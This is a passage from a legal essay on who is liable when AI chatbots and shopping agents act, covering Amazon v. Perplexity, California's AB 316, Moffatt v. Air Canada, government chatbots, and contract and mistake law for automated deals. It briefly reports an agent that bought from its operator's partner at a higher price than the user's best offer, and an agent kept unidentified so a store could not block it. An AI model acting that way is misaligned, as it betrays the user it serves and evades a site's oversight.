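UNCITRAL's working group also considered a rule for deciding what a party intended or knew when software acted for it. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation. The final text contains no such rule and leaves the matter to judges. This could matter if, for example, the customer tells the chatbot that she needs the coat for a trip on 3 December, and it arrives on 5 December. If she had told a human assistant, agency law could have treated the assistant's knowledge as the shop's. A tool has no knowledge to pass on, so a court would need another reason to find that the shop knew, perhaps that the message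 was in its records.

### Whose act it is when an agent shops

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can now buy things for consumers. In the leading American decision on such agents so far, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide who enters Amazon's website when an AI agent shops there. The case did not concern a disputed purchase or a false statement.

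Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The browser requests the pages from Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, according to a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others that the court considered the clearest description of the system.

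Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, and it repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a signal that would have identified the Assistant as an AI agent and let Amazon block it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and under a similar California statute.

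The district court granted Amazon a temporary injunction on 9 March 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The court found strong evidence that Perplexity itself had entered customers' password-protected accounts, "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". At the hearing, the judge had indicated that the decision was close.

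On appeal, neither company argued that the Assistant was responsible for its own acts. Perplexity compared it to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at checkout, and said any intention behind the Assistant's actions was the user's. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide where to click. The Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so in Amazon's view its actions were Perplexity's.

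The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. The federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the person accessing Amazon's computers had to be the user or Perplexity. The court relied on a Supreme Court decision that "access" means entering a computer system, and held that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not, by themselves, mean that Perplexity had entered them.

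Earlier cases gave the court little guidance. In *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.*, the court had held a company liable for continuing to send messages through its users' Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop. But the court had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook. Another case involved a browser extension that passively collected data users received from Facebook, whereas the Assistant actively navigates a site.

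The court also relied on the *rule of lenity*, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's conduct were hacking, its users might be guilty of helping it hack. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

The court expressly limited its decision to "access" under the two statutes and the facts then before it, and did not establish a general regime for AI agents. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, or whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself enters the site. Because the appeal concerned a temporary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims.

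A seller could cite the decision against a consumer who disowned an agent's order, since the court treated the user as the person acting and the agent as a tool. But I would not give it much weight in such a dispute, because the rule of lenity has no role in an ordinary contract claim, and someone can enter a website without agreeing to everything an agent does there.

In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) welcomed the result as a better precedent than the district court's. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman was less sure that it would settle much. He expects courts to examine what each provider does to help its users, and to treat the provider as the legally relevant actor once it crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. That could lead to inconsistent decisions and expensive litigation. Goldman compares this to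 a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the murky facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG also relayed their purchase requests to make them harder to block.

If the user is the one entering the site, the user may also be the one breaking its rules. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman worries that websites will respond with more contractual barriers, and that people will become legally liable because they haven't checked whether a site allows them to visit in a particular way.

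Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Because the August decision depended on the facts then before the court, proof that those facts were wrong could reopen the question of who entered the site.

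Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. In a pop-up, it told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised AI agent broke the store's conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". This makes the agent's visit a matter between Amazon and its customer. Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. This also affects attribution, because a merchant that can't tell an agent from its user has no reason to ask what the agent is allowed to buy.

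### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), which introduced this rule, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

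The ban was largely a precaution. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) reported no examples of such a defence succeeding, and cited Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" as one that failed. The bill's supporters were mostly concerned with harms more serious than a lost refund. In the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell, who wrote the bill, referred to cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

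TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In the coat example, the shop could not say that the chatbot had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the customer would have bought the coat anyway, that a vendor's faulty update was partly to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen the false answer.

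The ban is narrow because it still allows a defendant to argue about foreseeability. A defendant can't say "the AI did it by itself", but it can say "we had no way of knowing that the AI would do it". The same technical evidence may support both arguments, but the foreseeability argument concerns the company's own conduct, such as what it tested and which complaints it had received. The plaintiff still has to prove everything else that the claim requires.

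AB 316 bars a developer, a firm that modified the system and the business that used it from blaming the AI, but each may still blame the others. Article 7, by contrast, selects one responsible person. AB 316 defines artificial intelligence as a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A language model clearly fits this definition, but a rule-based chatbot that looks for keywords may not, so the statute might not have covered Air Canada's chatbot. It is also unclear how much the statute adds to a contract claim, where the customer has to show an agreement rather than a harm.

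Similarly, under Article 10 of the UN model law, a party doesn't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system, unless other law provides otherwise.

### The case for and against treating AI agents as legal agents

The security technologist Bruce Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. He compares them with human workers in a passage quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for their errors, and it would be bound by a contract its human agent signed in its name. Schneier argues that a business should not be able to avoid such obligations by replacing its staff with faulty software.

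This is a good argument for holding businesses responsible, but the tool theory also does that, in some cases more strictly. If a court treated a company's chatbot fully as an agent, the company could use the defences in agency law and argue that the chatbot lacked authority or had acted outside the scope of its employment (a "frolic"). To achieve what Schneier wants, a court would have to apply the rules that make principals responsible without importing all of their exceptions.

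Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* defends agency law on practical grounds. It argues that nobody can foresee all the complications AI agents will cause, so any framework that a few people design from scratch will fail, whereas courts can update existing agency law as cases arise. For example, its doctrine of apparent authority lets a court ask what a particular customer could reasonably believe about a particular chatbot. The tool theory has no equivalent at the attribution stage and leaves that question to contract and tort law.

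Kolt (2026) considers agency law more useful for identifying problems with AI agents than for solving them. An AI agent may know things that its user doesn't, has discretion over how to do its task, and may not serve the user loyally. Human agents pose the same problems, and the usual remedies are to give them the right incentives, monitor them and enforce their duties. Kolt doubts that these remedies will work well on systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A shop can warn or dismiss an assistant who keeps inventing refund rules, but the threat of dismissal doesn't make a chatbot more careful. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure.

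Critics also object that several parties may control an AI agent. *AI Agents are not ready* accepts that AI agents resemble human ones in having open-ended tasks and acting on the world, but points out that agency law presumes one principal and one agent. A shopping agent, by contrast, follows both its user's request and the standing instructions of the company that runs it, and its behaviour also depends on how a model provider trained it.

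Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that existing agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such behind-the-scenes parties, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it. Riedl and Desai's example of the agent that passed over an offer of $425 and bought from its company's partner at $450 shows the difficulty. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, but the software owes no such duty. Unless the law makes the company behind it a fiduciary, the user may have no one to hold to that duty.

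Some recent proposals would place the duty on that company. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* recommends that both the firm that trains the underlying model and the firm that offers the agent to users be fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. They would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act with similar duties that users could not waive, according to the news site Forkast.

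These proposals avoid the problem that software can't owe duties, and are compatible with the tool theory. A court could treat the purchase as the user's own act and still hold the firm that ran the agent liable to the user for disloyalty. This would protect a seller who had no way of knowing what the user wanted. In Riedl and Desai's example, an innocent seller would keep the $450, and the user would claim the extra $25 from the firm. A seller that had paid the firm to steer buyers its way would have a much weaker case for the same protection.

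## Damages for relying on a false answer

Attributing a false answer to a company does not by itself entitle the customer to money. She also needs a legal ground for her claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known chatbot case, that ground was negligent misrepresentation. The nine-page decision concerns a few hundred Canadian dollars and covers every element of the tort. It leaves open several points on which a better-prepared company might have had more success.

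### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

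The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's false answer linked to a page titled "Bereavement travel", which correctly said that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip. Moffatt did not read that page, according to the law firm Lerners.

Moffatt also called the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The tribunal had no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming the reduced fare after the flight. Moffatt then bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, on 16 November, a ticket back for $845.38.

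Moffatt first applied for the discount on 17 November, a day before the return flight. Because Moffatt had not yet taken that flight, it might have qualified even under the airline's real policy, but the tribunal did not discuss this. The airline refused, and the two sides exchanged emails for months. In February 2023, Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

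### The five elements

Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, read Moffatt's complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, though Moffatt had no lawyer and never used the term. Moffatt therefore had to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss.

The tribunal established the duty of care in one sentence, because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. The duty would be harder to establish against a firm that only developed the software. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, calls it "the big unanswered question" whether such a firm owes a duty to consumers with whom it has no contract. The chatbot's answer was easy to prove false, since it contradicted the airline's own page.

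The finding of carelessness is much less well supported. A company must take reasonable care to make its statements accurate, and the tribunal found that Air Canada had not done so because it had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. These are good reasons for a customer to believe the chatbot, but they are weak evidence of how carefully the airline had prepared it. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman makes a similar criticism in *Moffatt v. Air Canada: A Misrepresentation by an AI Chatbot* (2024), where he suggests that the airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot, and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent.

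The same two reasons support the finding on reliance much better. Moffatt could not have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. On the loss, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. It found this consistent with Moffatt's behaviour, including asking about the discount beforehand and pursuing the refund afterwards.

Air Canada denied liability for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity, called the argument "remarkable", and rejected it. The phrase about a separate entity is thus the tribunal's paraphrase, although *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) and many other accounts quote it as the airline's own words.

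The airline also objected that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure for bereavement fares, but the chatbot had misdescribed that procedure. The airline then relied on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, without supplying a copy of the relevant part. The tribunal held that a company can't prove a contractual defence by merely asserting what the contract says. It did not have to decide whether the airline's terms could have excluded liability for a false answer.

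### From $380 to $812.02

Air Canada filed a standard denial of all Moffatt's allegations but offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. The tribunal inferred that the evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted the $380 fare that an Air Canada employee had quoted by telephone. Moffatt had claimed $880, assuming that the $380 included taxes and airport charges. The tribunal added these to the reduced fare, which brought the damages below $880.

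| | Moffatt paid | Price with the bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 |
| Total stated by the tribunal | $1,630.36 | $979.48 |

The difference between the totals is $650.88. With $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. It wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered as a goodwill gesture, but it couldn't show that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

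Two $10 errors made the award $20 too low. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 together, and the tribunal's figures for the reduced outward flight ($380 + $62.12 + $22.11) add up to $464.23. Without these errors, the same method gives $670.88.

### Why the award looks like an enforced promise

In the coat example, damages for the false answer followed the *reliance measure*. A contract for ninety days would have given the customer the *expectation measure*, which is the full value of the promise. The tribunal in Moffatt's case said it was applying the reliance measure, but Moffatt would have received the same $650.88 if the chatbot's answer had been a binding promise.

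The tribunal calculated this figure with another formula, the price paid minus the "actual market value" of the purchase. It took $380 to be "the bereavement fare's market value". But a bereavement fare is a discount for a small group of passengers. A seat's market value is closer to what other passengers pay, which for a flight the next day was presumably about the full fare. Applied strictly, the formula would have given Moffatt little or nothing.

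A strict reliance measure would instead depend on what Moffatt would have done after receiving a correct answer.

| What Moffatt would have done | Loss on the tribunal's figures |
|---|---|
| Applied for the discount before flying | $650.88 |
| Stayed at home | $1,630.36 minus the value of the trip |
| Paid the full fare and flown anyway | Nothing |

The tribunal's finding that Moffatt would not have paid the full fare excludes the last possibility. If Moffatt would have stayed at home, the loss is $1,630.36 minus what the trip was worth to Moffatt. This equals the award only if the trip was worth $979.48. If it was worth $1,500, the loss was $130.36. Few courts would want to put a price on travelling to one's family after a death, which may be a practical reason for using the fare instead.

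The best justification for the award is that, with a correct answer, Moffatt would probably have applied before flying. Air Canada did offer a discount, and Moffatt had already phoned to ask how large it was. The chatbot was wrong only about the deadline, so a correct answer could have led to the same reduced price. If so, the two measures of damages happen to give the same amount. But the tribunal did not find that Moffatt would have applied before flying, and a passenger leaving the next day might not have had time to get the discount approved.

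The expectation and reliance measures can produce different awards when a chatbot invents a benefit that the company never offered. Suppose an airline's chatbot promises students half their fare back, and a student buys a $1,000 ticket. Under the expectation measure, she recovers $500. Under the reliance measure, she recovers $100 if she would otherwise have flown with a rival for $900, and nothing if she would have bought the same ticket anyway. Language models are prone to inventing policies, so customers who read *Moffatt* as guaranteeing whatever a chatbot promised may recover less than they expect.

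### What kind of chatbot it was

Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but a spokesperson later said it was "developed before generative AI capabilities … became available", according to National Magazine. This is consistent with the dates, since Moffatt used the chatbot nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sookman had discussed the case as one about AI, but after learning of the statement he added a note that the chatbot "was not developed using AI". His note goes a little further than the airline's statement, which rules out a modern language model but not the machine learning that older chatbots sometimes used to match questions to stored answers.

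The other evidence that a language model wrote the false sentence is weak, and a person most likely wrote it. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2024) treats the chatbot as a language model with retrieval because its answer came with a supporting link, but a stored text can also contain a link. Crocker, an Air Canada executive quoted on downes.ca, spoke of heavy spending on AI for customer service, but a company can invest in new software while an old program is still answering its customers.

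This limits what we can conclude from the case about language models. If someone at Air Canada wrote the answer, an employee could have found the error by comparing one stored text with one web page, and not doing so looks careless. A company using a language model can't check every answer in advance. It might show that it had tested thousands of conversations, corrected the errors it found and still missed one. The tribunal said it makes no difference whether information comes from a static page or a chatbot, but that remark is about who is responsible for a statement, not how much testing counts as reasonable care.

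Sookman expects later cases to focus on training and testing. In the National Magazine article, he asks whether customers can reasonably rely on an AI system that they know to be unreliable. The argument that they can't is stronger when the answer is odd than when it is plausible. A customer may know that chatbots make mistakes and still have no reason to doubt a return period of ninety days, especially if the company provided the chatbot so that people would not have to ask its staff.

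Proof may also be harder. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the airline admitted that the words were misleading. A customer who didn't save a language model's answer may not get the same answer by asking again, and would then have to rely on the company's logs.

### Criticism and later use

The Civil Resolution Tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. A few days later, in the email discussion *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Daly, Allan and Low (2024) tried to explain why the airline had argued so little. Daly pointed out that lawyers generally may not represent parties before this tribunal, and that an employee had appeared for Air Canada. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, thought the decision analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

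Allan wondered whether Air Canada had borrowed its main argument from defamation law, where some courts have held that Google is not responsible for search results produced without human intervention. The comparison would not have helped Air Canada much, because a search engine mostly displays what others have written, whereas the chatbot was stating the airline's own terms. Low thought the tribunal's answer on responsibility "must be correct" for any technology, predictable or not. He was more interested in the missing tariff and asked whether it contained an *entire agreement clause*, a term under which only the written contract counts, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

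According to the University of Ottawa's *Air Canada chatbot court case*, Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau had argued in an earlier book chapter that such a decision was to be expected.

Lawyers in other countries still use the Air Canada case as a starting point. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) begins with it to consider whether a South African company is responsible for its chatbot's misleading statements. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* uses it to warn firms that classify AI systems by what they are allowed to do. Air Canada was liable even though its chatbot "only spoke" and could not issue a ticket or a refund.

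### When the false answer comes from the state

People who rely on wrong advice from a public body often have less protection than Air Canada's customers. The leading American authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former civilian employee of the Navy, received a disability pension that he would lose if he earned more than a statutory limit. When he asked the Navy's personnel staff about the limit, they gave him wrong information, orally and in writing. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of benefits.

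An appeals court ruled for Richmond under *estoppel*, a doctrine that can stop people from going back on a statement once someone else has relied on it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that the government may pay money from the federal Treasury only where a statute authorises it, so an employee's mistake could not entitle Richmond to benefits that the law denied him.

The reason is that the US Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending. In a later dispute about annual leave, the federal personnel agency, OPM, explained that officials could otherwise commit the Treasury to payments against the wishes of Congress by making unauthorised statements. Unlike the Navy's staff, who had no power to change the limit on Richmond's earnings, Air Canada wrote its own refund policy and could have made an exception for Moffatt.

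The rule protects public money at the expense of people who did what a careful citizen should do. Richmond asked before he acted and had the answer in writing. The rule also weakens agencies' financial incentive to give correct answers, because they don't have to pay when they misinform someone.

### The US tax authority's automated assistant

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, offers an online tool called the Interactive Tax Assistant. A taxpayer clicks on a topic and answers a series of questions, and the tool then displays a response (Cauble 2026). Rule-based chatbots use the same design. Other federal agencies have given their tools names, such as "Emma" for immigration and "Aidan" for student aid, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment.

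*The Inequity of Informal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) distinguishes formal tax law, such as statutes and regulations, from the IRS's explanations to the public. Blank and Osofsky also tested the IRS's online tax assistant on common questions about deductions for work clothes, medical expenses and gifts to charity. According to Procedurally Taxing, several of its answers were inconsistent with the law because it simplified the rules, asked too few questions and left out legal requirements. A shop's chatbot makes the same kind of error when it never asks whether a customer belongs to the loyalty scheme.

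Some of these errors may be deliberate compromises. In one example, the assistant tells a taxpayer with unusual circumstances that she can't deduct the cost of a home health aide, which is arguably wrong. TaxProf Blog's *Exceptional Cases* (2025) reports that Blank and Osofsky suspect the IRS chose answers that are right for most taxpayers even if they are wrong for a few. That may be a sensible way to design a help page, but the taxpayer who receives the wrong answer pays too much tax and may never find out, so a right to compensation would be of little use to her.

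Other answers are too generous. Cauble's *Exceptional Cases* (2025) discusses an example from Blank and Osofsky's book in which a recent graduate with a new job asks the assistant whether the cost of an MBA would be deductible. The assistant wrongly leads the graduate to believe that it would. If the degree costs $60,000 and the graduate pays tax at 22%, it seems $13,200 cheaper than it is. Relying on the tool doesn't entitle the graduate to better tax treatment, as Notice & Comment explains. A graduate who would not have enrolled without the expected deduction has suffered much the same kind of loss as Moffatt, but has no comparable remedy.

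The position is similar when a human gives the advice. *Tax Court Ruling* (Berry, 2026) reports that in *Matto*, decided in July 2026, the US Tax Court held that oral advice from an IRS representative is not legally binding.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand local rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages. When journalists tested it in March 2024, it told them that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that all three answers were wrong, though landlords can refuse vouchers in rare cases.

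The chatbot was also inconsistent. It told a tenants' lawyer that New Yorkers could not withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs. When The Markup asked it the lawyer's question twice in the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer had received.

The city responded with stronger warnings, telling users on the website not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice and later requiring them to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it. Such warnings would make reasonable reliance harder to prove in a claim like Moffatt's. But when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes, so a business owner could argue that the city had contradicted its own warnings.

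*Richmond* concerned the federal Treasury and doesn't settle what a city owes. But even if New York were liable as Air Canada was, many users would recover little. Suppose a café owner follows the chatbot's advice and keeps $200 of her staff's tips each week for twenty weeks. She has to repay her staff the $4,000, because the city's mistake doesn't take away their right to it. She couldn't recover that sum from the city under the reliance measure, because she would never have had the money if the chatbot had answered correctly. Her only losses would be any penalties and legal costs.

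Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluded to the Air Canada case during a panel in March 2024. "That can't happen to government," he said, meaning that the city could not risk losing the public's trust. Mayor Eric Adams kept the city's chatbot online and promised to fix it.

His successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the city's chatbot to save money. In January 2026, he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, with a notice that its "beta test has ended", according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In October, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule barring private companies' automated customer service from repeatedly giving irrelevant or incorrect information, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026).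 Companies would also have to tell customers they are dealing with an automated system and let them speak to a person instead.

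## When an automated promise forms a contract, and when it can be undone

If an airline's chatbot invents a student discount, a student who would have bought the same ticket anyway can get the discount only if it became a term of her contract. A court would first decide whether her dealings with the chatbot formed a contract that included the discount. If they did, the airline could still try to undo the contract by arguing that the discount was a mistake.

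### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

An *offer* is a proposal definite enough for the other side to create a contract by agreeing to it, and *acceptance* is that agreement. A general page about returns may be too vague to be an offer. But if a customer asks the chatbot about a particular coat, reads that she will have ninety days to return it and then pays, she has a good argument that the ninety days were part of the offer she accepted. If the chatbot had mentioned the ninety days only after she paid, that would have been a promise to change an existing contract, which under English law generally binds the shop only if the customer gives something in return.

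Courts apply an *objective test* to offers and acceptances. They ask what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood the company to mean, whatever its managers privately intended. The shop therefore can't defeat the claim just by proving that nobody there wanted to give ninety days. But a customer who knows the shop doesn't mean what its chatbot wrote can't hold the shop to it.

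In the dispute over BMW Toronto's chatbot, Quinn, much would have depended on the order of the messages. Quinn offered Zack Giacomelli about $27,000 for his car, and he asked for $28,000. According to The Autopian, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". The sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer only after that reply.

The UCDA, an association of car dealers in Ontario, argues in *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?* that there was no contract, because a counter-offer rejects the original offer and the dealership withdrew before Giacomelli had accepted anything. It also says that Ontario law requires a written and signed contract, and that the chatbot lacked the OMVIC registration that human salespeople must have.

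This account leaves out Quinn's reply to the counter-offer. If "sounds reasonable" was an acceptance, the parties had agreed on $28,000 before the consultant phoned, and it was too late to withdraw. But an appointment to "lock in" a price suggests that the deal was still open, and the missing signature would have been a further obstacle. A court might well have sided with the dealership.

The price gave Giacomelli little reason for suspicion. It matched the balance of his car loan, according to the OECD's *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). Hughes thought it "quite a reasonable offer" in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026). But the dealership's staff then offered only $20,000.

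### Contracts that no human reviews

Courts long ago rejected the argument that nobody makes an offer when a simple machine deals with the customer, and a company might make a similar argument about a chatbot because it has no intentions. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a case about automated cryptocurrency trading, the Singapore Court of Appeal drew on two English precedents. In the first, a 1971 case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by paying. The second, from 2007, concerned software that let brokers buy insurance for their customers. The software calculated quotes and issued policies on criteria the insurers had set in advance, and the court held that an insurer could be bound by a policy it did not yet know about.

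American legislatures have settled by statute that programs can form contracts. Section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, lets two programs make a contract for their users. The Massachusetts version, published by the state's General Court as *Section 14*, allows this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The section also covers contracts between a program and a human. The human must do something they are free to refuse, and must know or have reason to know that it will cause the program to complete the deal.

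A customer who presses "Pay now" clearly meets this condition, but one who types "deal" to a chatbot that can't take payments or place orders may not, because she may have no reason to think her message completes anything.

New York is the only state that has not adopted UETA, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes, but the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies there too. Under E-SIGN, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Article 5 of the UN *Model Law on Automated Contracting* similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it.

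Because of the word "solely", these statutes remove only one objection to an automated contract. A shop can't get out of a contract just because no employee read the chatbot's answer, but it can still argue that the answer was too vague to be an offer or that the customer knew it was wrong.

### Whom the American error rule protects

Section 10 of UETA deals with errors in electronic transactions. Its most important rule protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. For example, a customer who wants one coat may type "11" and send the order. If the shop's website gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the order. She has to tell the shop promptly once she notices the error, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the coats, and not have benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

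A shop whose chatbot wrongly promises ninety days can't use this rule, because it protects only individuals who make a mistake while using someone else's program. Section 10 also has a rule for parties who have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If one party followed the procedure and the other didn't, but would have caught the error by doing so, the party that followed it can undo the transaction. That may help two wholesalers, but shops rarely agree on such procedures with their customers. In other cases, section 10 leaves the matter to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake.

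Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the rule for individuals more broadly. In their example, a shopping agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and they argue that the customer can reverse the purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error. The rule's wording only partly supports this, because it covers an error "made by the individual", which would include a customer typing "100" by mistake but not an agent ordering 100 mugs when she asked for one.

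It is also unclear whether her own shopping agent counts as the program of "another person", and whether she could use the rule against the mug seller. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the effects of these provisions are "largely untested". They advise firms to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final. This is sensible on either reading, but the customer then has to do some of the work she wanted the agent to do.

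### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

A company that wants to escape its chatbot's promise has to rely on the law of mistake. A mistake is *unilateral* when only one party is wrong, and courts usually ask whether the other party knew or should have known about it. In *Quoine*, the judges had to apply this test to a contract that two programs had made while no one was monitoring them.

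Quoine ran a platform for trading cryptocurrencies. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program written by Mr Boonen that calculated its prices from other orders on the platform. If there were too few orders, the program used a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin for one ether. In April 2017, Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, and its platform stopped receiving prices from other markets. This left too few orders on the platform, so B2C2's program switched to the deep price.

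Two of Quoine's other customers were trading with borrowed money. The platform's software began closing their positions and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, which was now B2C2's. The programs made thirteen trades at about 250 times the market rate, which implies a market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract because the platform's terms made completed orders irreversible.

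Singapore law recognises two kinds of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of law, a contract is voidable, meaning the mistaken party can have it set aside, if the other party at least should have known of the mistake and also behaved unconscionably, for instance through sharp practice.

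Four of the five judges ruled for B2C2. They began with *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer, thinking they were old when they were new. The English judges distinguished a mistake about what the contract promises from a mistake about the facts behind it. The trainer was bound even if the farmer knew that the trainer thought the oats were old. He could escape the contract only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought it promised old oats.

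The majority treated the customers' error as a mistake about background facts. Both programs had worked as their programmers had designed them to, so there was no mistake about the price at which they would trade. The two customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would not fail, but its reliability was not a term of their contracts with B2C2.

The majority also asked what B2C2 had known, in case the mistake was of a kind that could undo the contract. Nobody at the firm knew about the trades while they were happening, but the programs were deterministic, so the judges looked to Boonen, who had determined the output by writing the program. They asked whether he had written it with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken party would ever accept the deep price, and whether he had acted to exploit such a mistake.

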